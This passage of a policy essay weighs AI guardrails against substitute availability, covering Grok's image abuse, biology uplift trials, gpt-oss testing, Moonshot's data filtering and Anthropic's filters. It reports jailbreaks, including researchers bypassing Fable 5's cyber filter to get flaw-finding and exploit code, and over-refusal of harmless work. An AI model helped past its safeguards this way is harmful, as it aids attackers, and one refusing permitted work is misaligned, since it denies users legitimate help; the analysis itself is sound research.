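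The picture could therefore reach the victim and her followers where she had posted the original, an audience that a nudify site does not provide. Most of these users also didn't seem to want what nudify sites sell. Many asked for bikinis and suggestive poses, which are milder than a fake nude, and AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough. Most of them probably would not have gone to a nudify site otherwise. More likely, they saw others making these images and joined in. If so, they were opportunistic misusers, and most of the harm would not otherwise have happened.

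That conclusion would be firmer if anyone had tracked traffic to nudify sites through January. A sharp drop would have suggested that Grok was taking their users. Some of the surge was also a fad that Musk's post encouraged, so a less famous company could release the same feature and see much less abuse. Harm depends on how many people encounter an unguarded product as well as on what it can do, as Williams and colleagues argued about accidents.

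CIR also draws a comparison with ChatGPT, which filters requests, and Google's Nano Banana, which prohibits sexually explicit content. Abuse of both has been far less visible, and CIR takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards work. But abuse of these tools would be less visible anyway, because the pictures they make do not appear automatically in a public feed. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED reporting that people had used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis.

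The guardrail burdens honest users little here. Only 57 of the 1,526 requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed were from people who presented themselves as the person in the picture. Refusing all 1,526 would have inconvenienced at most a few dozen people who wanted a revealing picture of themselves, although a clumsy filter would also block some other, harmless edits. Refusing to analyse malicious software burdens honest users much more, because defenders have good reasons to make the same request as attackers.

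### Whether abusers move when a site closes

The best evidence for displacement concerns websites where people share sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known of these sites, closed after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked at what happened on three other forums.

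For each forum, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the law. The mix is an estimate of what would have happened without the law and the closure. If deepfake posts then rise while the mix stays level, the gap is the estimated effect.

Activity did not fall. A forum the researchers call Website A gained an average of 737 deepfake posts a week over its control, and a section of Website B for AI-made images gained 103. The request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained 3,294, but this result is statistically weaker because only nine other boards were available for comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity elsewhere.

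The increase seems too large for that to explain all of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in the comparison data they cite. Even if users had posted them all within five years, that would average fewer than 190 a week, about a quarter of Website A's gain alone. Better image generators could explain much of the rest. They would increase deepfake posts without affecting other kinds of pornography, so a synthetic control estimate would wrongly include that increase in the law's effect. Website A's rise also began in March, before the House vote.

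The study shows that closing one well-known site was not enough to reduce sharing elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about guardrails on image generators, since uploading a finished picture to a different forum takes almost no effort. The data end in September 2025, months before platforms had to comply with the law's removal rules.

### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

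The fall did not last, and IWF announced that it had found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 such reports in the first six months of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, although some of that rise may come from more children learning that they can report them.

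These figures count only what analysts found, and someone with a private copy of an image model can make thousands of pictures that nobody else sees. They are also not comparable to the estimate of 23,000 Grok images of children, which included children in swimwear and covered 11 days on one website. None of the counts can isolate the effect of a particular model's release. But they do show that the harm was still growing years after the first tools became available, so we cannot assume that everyone inclined to cause it had already started.

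### Why the absence of a biological attack proves little

Biologists have published research on dangerous viruses several times over the objections of people who feared misuse:

- In 2005, scientists published the complete genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people, and reported that they had rebuilt it.
- In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published experiments in which H5N1 bird flu became able to spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board had first asked them to leave out details, then accepted revised papers.
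- In 2018, a Canadian team described how it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company.

No known attack has followed from any of them, though the information has been in libraries for years. People who think biology guardrails are pointless can fairly point this out, but two decades can easily pass without a rare event. Suppose that each year since 2005 has had the same small chance of an attack based on published research, and that an attack would kill a million people.

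| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of no attack in 21 years | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 10,000 |
| 3% | 53% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 11% | 100,000 |

The absence of attacks so far is good evidence against the last row of the table, but almost no evidence against the first two. A year or two of data can show a change of a few per cent in ordinary crimes, whereas the first clear data point for an attack like this could be a disaster.

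The record also doesn't show why nothing happened. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, or perhaps the people who want to cannot turn a paper into a working virus. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it tried and failed to cause mass casualties with biological agents in the 1990s. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with the nerve gas sarin. If a lack of practical skill is what has protected us, the papers may have been fairly safe to publish before there were AI tutors, but that is little evidence that it is safe to release a model that can explain them, answer questions and work out why an experiment failed.

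Aum's switch from biological to chemical weapons was displacement, but it reduced the harm because nerve gas does not spread from person to person. A guardrail that pushes an attacker from a contagious weapon to a non-contagious one can prevent most of the harm even if the attack still happens.

### What trials with novices have found

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Companies need such trials because test scores alone have not settled whether models meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out such help.

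Anthropic ran a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The models had no safeguards, so the trial measured roughly how much a successful jailbreak would have helped. The groups were small, and writing a good plan falls short of acquiring a weapon.

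A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used eight sets of computer-based problems and gave people up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9 times). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

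About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' guardrails. This weakens the case for those guardrails, because a filter that novices barely notice prevents very little. But the result supports improving the filters as much as removing them, and companies have changed their biology safeguards since then.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a harder test, in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with only the internet.

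| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

About four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

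This trial is the best evidence that AI had not yet turned novices into capable virologists. Nine out of ten participants failed, whatever help they had. But so few finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time.

The computer and laboratory results are consistent if models could already explain biology well in 2025 and novices were limited mainly by their lack of hands-on skill. A guardrail on biological knowledge would then have prevented little harm by novices that year. It would have mattered more for people who had laboratory training but lacked specialist knowledge, whom neither study tested. Models have improved a great deal since. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule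 out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model as they feared a skilled adversary would, making it as good as possible at dangerous biology. They also let it browse the web and compared it with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. The researchers would have learned little from testing the version with its refusals intact, because anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away.

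Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which people could already download, performed about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, which is partly why OpenAI released it.

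OpenAI made the availability argument properly: it named the harm, tested real substitutes and assumed that the guardrails would fail. However, its conclusion was about capability, and risk also depends on how many people a release reaches. Two equally capable models do not add equal risk if one reaches twenty times as many people. CAISI's download figures showed that OpenAI's model was far more popular than a later Kimi model the same length of time after release.

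Small increases can also add up if the next developer uses gpt-oss as its baseline. Comparing each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest ones, would show the total increase.

### Why a delay can save lives even if the attack still comes

A guardrail that only delays an epidemic can still save lives, because the death toll depends on the defences in place when the epidemic begins. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines from large trials about 330 days later, in December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. Suppose an attack starts an epidemic that kills 20,000 people a day until a vaccine arrives. It would kill 6.6 million people if the vaccine took 330 days and 2 million if it took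 100, so delaying the attack until the faster system exists would save 4.6 million lives.

A delay also shortens the period of danger. Suppose a model gives attackers a new capability that carries a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, until better defences remove the risk at the start of 2032. If attackers get it at the start of 2027, the total risk over the five years is 4.9%. If they get it a year later, the total is 3.9%. If the attack would kill a million people, that one-year delay would save almost 10,000 lives on average. A four-month delay, about the recent average lag between closed and open-weight models in general ability, would save roughly 3,000.

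Some defences against engineered viruses take time to put in place. Companies that make custom DNA can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but how well this works depends on their screening software. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed some of them. They warned the companies privately, helped to improve the software and published their findings in October 2025. Regular testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses could give health authorities an earlier warning, but someone has to build the testing network first.

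None of this helps if attackers already have an equally good open-weight model or, as with Toner's adaptation buffer, if nobody uses the extra time. The argument for delay is strongest when a new model is well ahead of every substitute and a specific defence is already being built.

### When guardrails slow the defences too

Vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack, such as how a virus enters cells, why some strains spread better and how a virus might escape immunity. A model that refuses to answer them may slow the work that the delay is supposed to make possible. The published virus research could also help both defense and attack. Scientists used the 1918 virus to study why it was so deadly, and supporters of the H5N1 papers argued that health authorities could use them to watch for the dangerous mutations in birds.

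In the example above, the danger depends on how long attackers have the capability before the new defences are ready. A guardrail that delays attackers by twelve months and defences by three shortens that period by nine months. If it delayed defences by fifteen months instead, it would lengthen the period by three months and make everyone less safe. A company therefore needs to estimate both delays, but most arguments about biology guardrails include an estimate of only one.

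When a new model is well ahead of its substitutes, guardrails probably delay defences much less than they delay attackers. After a vaccine candidate is designed, much of the remaining time goes to clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, which a chatbot's refusals hardly affect. Refusals could hinder early research more, especially if a filter reacts to the name of any dangerous virus. Campbell's count of refusals covers cyber defenders, so it doesn't show how often biologists are refused.

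Defenders are also easier for a developer to identify in biology than in computer security, where they include volunteers and small businesses all over the world. Most people who develop vaccines or run disease surveillance work for universities, companies or public agencies. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses already have to satisfy safety officers and, in many countries, a licensing authority. A developer can check those credentials and give such laboratories a less restricted model without giving it to everyone.

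## Whether early deployment practice sets later standards

Some people would keep a guardrail even if they accept that it prevents little harm today, because they expect current practice to become the norm for later models, which may be far more dangerous and have no substitutes. In 2026, for example, a company might let its models write exploits because GLM-5.3 will write them anyway. By 2028 it might have a model that can break into almost any network, and customers who have never seen its models refuse to write an exploit.

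If early deployment practice sets later standards, a guardrail could be worth keeping for the habit it preserves, even when removing it would add no risk beyond what widely available technology already poses. But early mistakes would also persist, and those can include needless restrictions.

### How a practice becomes a standard

Users come to depend on a product as it is. If a security company builds a tool on a model that freely analyses malicious software and sells the tool to 500 hospitals, a filter added to the model later may break the tool, and both the company and the hospitals will object. Chatbot users can be just as attached. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, so the protests delayed the change by about six months.

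Developers also copy each other. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one company commits to a safety measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. Looser rules can spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors' behaviour in October 2024. Williams and colleagues report that by April 2025, five other companies had frameworks that compared their own risk with that of competitors' models or existing tools.

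Four of the five companies published their versions in February 2025, the month of an international AI summit in Paris, because companies had promised governments to publish frameworks by then. The deadline doesn't explain why so many chose similar wording, which could be imitation. A copied clause can also be dropped, as when Google DeepMind removed one of its comparisons seven months later.

When courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, they can treat common practice as the legal standard, but they don't have to. In 1928, two American tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but an appeals court still held the owners liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An AI company could therefore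 defend itself by showing that no competitor refused a certain request, but it might still lose.

Some new laws give companies' own practice more weight. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. A company that promises less therefore has fewer promises it can be fined for breaking. The European Union's code of practice also calls for companies to write frameworks, but it sets criteria for what they must contain.

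Which companies a regulator treats as typical matters a great deal. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a regulator could require three times the median score while asking only for what at least one company had already promised.

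A practice can also last because it is hard to reverse. Open-weight release is the hardest to reverse, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it one-directional. A host can restore a filter, but this annoys people who have come to rely on its absence. X did so anyway within about two weeks when the public and regulators objected to Grok's sexual images, so users' dependence is a weak obstacle when the harm is obvious.

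All four mechanisms can preserve a bad guardrail as well as a good one. The argument for keeping a guardrail that prevents little harm therefore also depends on the premise that keeping it now makes a useful one easier to have later. Keeping it could have the opposite effect. For example, a student whose chatbot refuses to help her secure a server may conclude that all refusals are foolish and support removing the ones that matter. Keeping the means of restriction, such as working filters and staff who test them, is easier to defend than keeping every refusal those filters now produce.

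### Two ways that standards erode

When companies measure their risk against their competitors', the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues describe a fast version of this, a race to the bottom, in which one company lowers its safeguards and others follow to avoid losing business.

Suppose five equally popular chatbots each receive 1,000 requests a year for help with a crime, and each blocks 800 of them, so criminals get help 1,000 times a year in total. Company A then removes its guardrail, and the other four companies do the same. The harm those four add depends on how many of the people they had blocked would have switched to A anyway.

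| Blocked users who would switch to A | Criminal requests answered after A's removal | After all five remove their guardrails | Added by the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Half | 3,400 | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |

In the first row, A's competitors cause four-fifths of the increase. They can blame A for all of it only if every blocked user would have switched, which is also the assumption behind the availability argument.

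Grok could have started a race to loosen restrictions in January 2026, but it didn't. It drew enormous use by letting people publicly edit photos of strangers to undress them, yet ChatGPT and Google's image tools kept their restrictions. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, so competitors could see that they risked the same if they copied it. A company that quietly stopped refusing requests about software flaws would probably attract less attention.

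Standards can also erode through many small changes. Williams and colleagues compare this to the proverbial frog that fails to notice the water heating up. If ten releases each add 5% to the risk that existed just before them, the risk ends up about 63% higher than where it started.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
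| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

If each of ten releases raises risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase is about 63% rather than 50%, because the increases compound (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A company that limits risk increases to 10% would approve all ten releases if it compared each with the one before. If it compared each with the starting point, it would reject the second, which would bring the total increase to 10.25%.

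The calculation assumes that defences stay the same. If each release also helped defenders enough to cut the risk by 5%, the total risk would hardly change. A company making this argument has to measure defences as well as models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed what is safe to release, because looking at one release at a time will not reveal this.

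There is some evidence that company policies have gradually weakened. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had become weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Their study scored written promises, not harm, so it cannot show that the weaker promises made anyone less safe.

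### The weak encryption that outlived its rules

The clearest case of an early choice causing trouble long afterwards is the US restriction on exporting strong encryption, which the government treated as a weapon in the 1990s. American companies could sell strong versions at home, but the web browsers they sent abroad generally had to use keys of only 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so few that in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days with borrowed computers.

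Critics argued at the time that encryption was already widely available. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The government largely gave way and relaxed the rules in 2000.

But the weak encryption was already part of the web's technical standards. A server had to communicate with both American and exported browsers, so engineers had designed it to agree on a method with each visitor. The browser listed the methods it could use, and the server chose one. Many servers kept the "export-grade" methods on their lists long after anyone needed them. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

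1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network, such as a café's wifi, changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The server still supports it and sends back a weak 512-bit key.
4. A bug in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or change what passes between the browser and the site.

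Breaking an export-grade key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key until they restarted, so an attacker could break it once and then attack many visitors. When the researchers announced the attack, over a third of the secure websites whose certificates browsers trusted still offered export-grade keys.

Two months later, another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on encryption keys. It exploited a weakness in the standard itself, so it worked even on browsers without the FREAK bug. A shared default made the damage more widespread. About 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same large prime number, so after a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection to any of them in about a minute.

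The old methods survived for fifteen years mainly through neglect. Part of the reason was that keeping them seemed harmless, while removing them might cut off customers with old software. Once researchers had demonstrated the attacks, browser makers and website owners removed most of the old methods within months.

The comparison with AI guardrails is imperfect, because a chatbot's refusal to write an exploit does not weaken anyone's encryption. A closer equivalent would be a rule that made exported models worse at finding and repairing software flaws. Hospitals abroad would get a weaker defensive tool, and companies might build it into products they never updated. The encryption case still refutes the idea that starting with a restriction is always the cautious choice.

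### How 90 days became the convention

People who find software flaws often give developers 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing the details, but earlier practices were different. In 1993 a public mailing list called Bugtraq began publishing full details of flaws, often without waiting for a patch. CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. The 90-day limit became prominent only in 2014, when Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors.

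Google could make its 90-day deadline matter because it kept finding serious flaws and was willing to publish them. In January 2015 it published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. Google kept the deadline but allowed up to 14 extra days for developers that had a patch scheduled. By 2021, developers were fixing the flaws that Project Zero reported in 52 days on average, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Few developers could have doubted that Google would publish once the deadline passed, though they may have become faster for other reasons too.

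Other organisations followed without copying Google exactly. CERT/CC kept its 45-day deadline, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, generally allows 120 days. Google has changed its rules several times. Since 2021 it has usually waited another 30 days after a timely patch before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

This counts against the idea that whoever acts first sets the standard. The convention came two decades after the first widely used practice, and people adjusted it when it caused problems. Google could find the flaws itself and publish them without the other companies' agreement. An AI developer has less power over its competitors, because it can set a waiting period only for its own models.

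### What remained of GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released the smallest of four versions immediately and the largest that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse in the meantime. OpenAI hoped other developers would also adopt staged release.

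Some developers followed OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and others did not. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The next month, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model, all at once. Both appeared before OpenAI had released its full model, so the full capability became available earlier than OpenAI intended.

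| Model | Release | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Kept the weights and gave approved customers access through an API |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | Gave the weights to researchers who applied |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | Gave the weights to researchers who applied |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Let almost anyone download the weights, including for business use |

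Meta's process for approving access to LLaMA failed within about a week, when someone posted the weights on 4chan. Any of the many people who had copies by then could have done so. Researchers at Stanford University soon spent less than $600 retraining the smallest version to follow instructions. Meta's next release had no comparable restriction, and in September 2023 the French company Mistral launched its first model by posting a download link on social media.

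Careful release lasted longest at companies that also had a commercial reason for it. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model showed that an approval list offers little protection once hundreds of people hold the weights, but it did not force Meta to let businesses use its next model. Meta has said that selling access to models is not its business model, so it could give them away and benefit from other people's improvements. OpenAI sold access and kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 on its own computers.

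Other parts of the 2019 practice spread more widely. OpenAI published a short document on GPT-2's limits and suitable uses, and leading developers now publish much longer ones. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Developers might have adopted both practices without GPT-2, since large customers and governments wanted the same information.

Staged release of open-weight models nearly disappeared for three years. It returned once the models could do serious harm, when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai itself, now use that release as an example for other developers. The practice's return is some evidence against the fear that a dropped guardrail can't be restored, although every model that developers released in between is still available.

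### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative recent case is Moonshot AI's decision to weaken its own open-weight model. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Maier explains that Moonshot saw the model get better at exploiting software flaws as this later training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

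Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. Each received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The tasks used recently published flaws in software such as Linux, with the usual protections turned on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The released model still did better than Kimi K3.

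The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker could probably make up much of the difference by retrying. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 42% of attempts, solving 89% of tasks within four attempts and 94% within five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so retrying would help somewhat less than this.

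Tse and colleagues still rate filtering the training data as one of the most durable protections for open weights. But filtering out only security material left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge.

Moonshot also said that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI later found that the model attacked simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. This is consistent with Moonshot's aim, since newer closed models were better. It fits less well with the claim that the model was behind older ones, although AISI and Moonshot tested different skills.

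The principle compares capability but does not account for access. Most criminals could not get Mythos 5, so Moonshot could keep its promise and still give them an ability they lacked.

The limit also rises whenever closed models improve. AISI found that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July while open-weight models had become better at hacking. An open-weight developer that always stayed three months behind would satisfy the same rule in 2028 with a model far more dangerous than anything available today. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, though they also set fixed red lines.

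Some closed developers compare the risk of their models with that of open-weight models. If they relax their guardrails because open models have caught up, and open developers publish stronger models because closed ones have moved ahead, total risk can keep growing even though each group follows its own rule. To prevent this, at least one group would need a limit that does not depend on the other.

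### China's draft export controls

Eight days before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of some of the same abilities. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry, proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models and agents. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

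The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and price. This gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad, but it doesn't require guardrails.

The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Early practice therefore directly shapes the later rule, because whatever Chinese developers published before the controls stays outside them. The exemption is sensible, since no export rule can recall a downloaded file, but it could also encourage developers who expect strict final rules to publish models quickly.

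The Chinese government does not seem to want to end open release. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said on 22 October that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also said that the proposed restrictions would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that companies could keep selling their products "as usual".

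### Imitation, official pressure and commercial interest

Moonshot's decision would be good evidence that careful practice spreads if Moonshot had copied other developers. It could have followed OpenAI, which filtered dangerous chemistry and biology from the training data of gpt-oss in 2025 and defended that release partly by arguing that it would not substantially advance what open models could do. It could also have followed Z.ai, which delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking skills two months before Moonshot's announcement. But Moonshot's choice also suited its government and its business.

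The published draft can hardly have been the original cause, because Moonshot had to remove the data before or during training and then train a second version for comparison. Eight days would have been very little time to do that with a model of that size. But Moonshot may have expected the rules. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought a change in Chinese policy might be imminent. The American and British findings on Kimi K3's weak safeguards followed later that month (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Moonshot therefore had several months' warning that governments were paying attention.

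Moonshot also had money at stake. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that the company can keep selling subscriptions and API access after others start hosting its models. Those sales depend on foreign customers being willing and allowed to use the models, and the White House was reportedly considering a ban. Filtering the data seems to have done little harm to the model's performance. On one test of practical coding, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for the filtered model, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5.

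Expected regulation and commercial interest are enough to explain Moonshot's decision to filter, so it is weak evidence that the company was imitating other developers. The motive affects how long the filtering is likely to last. If Moonshot wanted to reassure customers, it may stop once filtering begins to weaken the coding ability they pay for. If it wanted to satisfy officials, the final export rules will matter more than what its competitors do.

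Developers outside China could provide a better test. Amazon, for example, does not need the Chinese government's permission to publish the weights of its models. Maier suggests that other companies could report the same comparison, with and without the security data. If several did so before any government asked them to, that would be much stronger evidence that one developer's practice can become a standard for the rest.

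## How to relax a guardrail in stages

A company that doubts one of its guardrails has several choices short of removing it. It can refuse fewer requests, lift the guardrail for verified defenders, or open the model to everyone and monitor its use. It can also give defenders a new model some months before anyone else, which is called a defender-first window. Publishing the weights should come last, because nobody can recall them.

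| Option | What it buys | What it costs | Who misses out | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower refusals | Honest users get more help without an identity check | Some harmful requests get past the narrower filter | Professionals whose ordinary work looks dangerous | Reviewers find harmful answers in the newly allowed area |
| Verified access | Defenders get the full capability while everyone else's guardrail stays | Staff time, and the risk of stolen or dishonest accounts | Small firms and volunteers | Approved accounts turn up in attacks, or applicants wait for months |
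| Monitored general access | Everyone can use most of the model, and the host can close accounts | Privacy, and harm done before the host reacts | People who cannot let a host keep their data | Victims notice misuse before the host does |
| Defender-first window | Time to repair weaknesses | Everyone else waits | Defenders the company did not choose | Flaws pile up faster than repairs, or a substitute appears early |
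| Open weights | Private use, modification and independence from one supplier | The developer loses monitoring and withdrawal for good | People without suitable computers | Copies without guardrails spread, and the developer cannot stop them |

In 2026, Anthropic tried everything on this list except open weights. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one company, and much of it from that company's own figures.

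### Narrower refusals

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The broad guardrail let people use Fable 5 for everything else while engineers worked on the filter.

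In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework benefited most. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

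The 85% figure measures the fall in diverted requests, not in mistakes. A filter that used to divert 1,000 requests a day would now divert 150, but it may still be diverting some harmless requests, and the 850 it now allows may include harmful ones. A company needs to sample both groups to know whether the filter is diverting the right requests.

Anthropic's cyber filter became stricter over the same summer. Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass that led to June's export controls. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough to exclude only foreigners, so it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

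Yet the technique had given users little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If this is right, honest programmers now face more refusals so that Fable 5 can withhold something widely available.

Anthropic defends blocking a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests as a way to make sure it catches the harmful ones. That is reasonable for a new filter, but if the margin catches very little, the company should shrink it. The stricter filter helped settle a dispute with the government, so Anthropic had a reason to adopt it even if it prevented no attacks.

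Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Availability affects a jailbreak's severity on this scale but doesn't determine it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, but a jailbreak that added little to existing tools could still be serious if it worked for every kind of attack and anyone could copy it from a website.

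### Verified access for defenders

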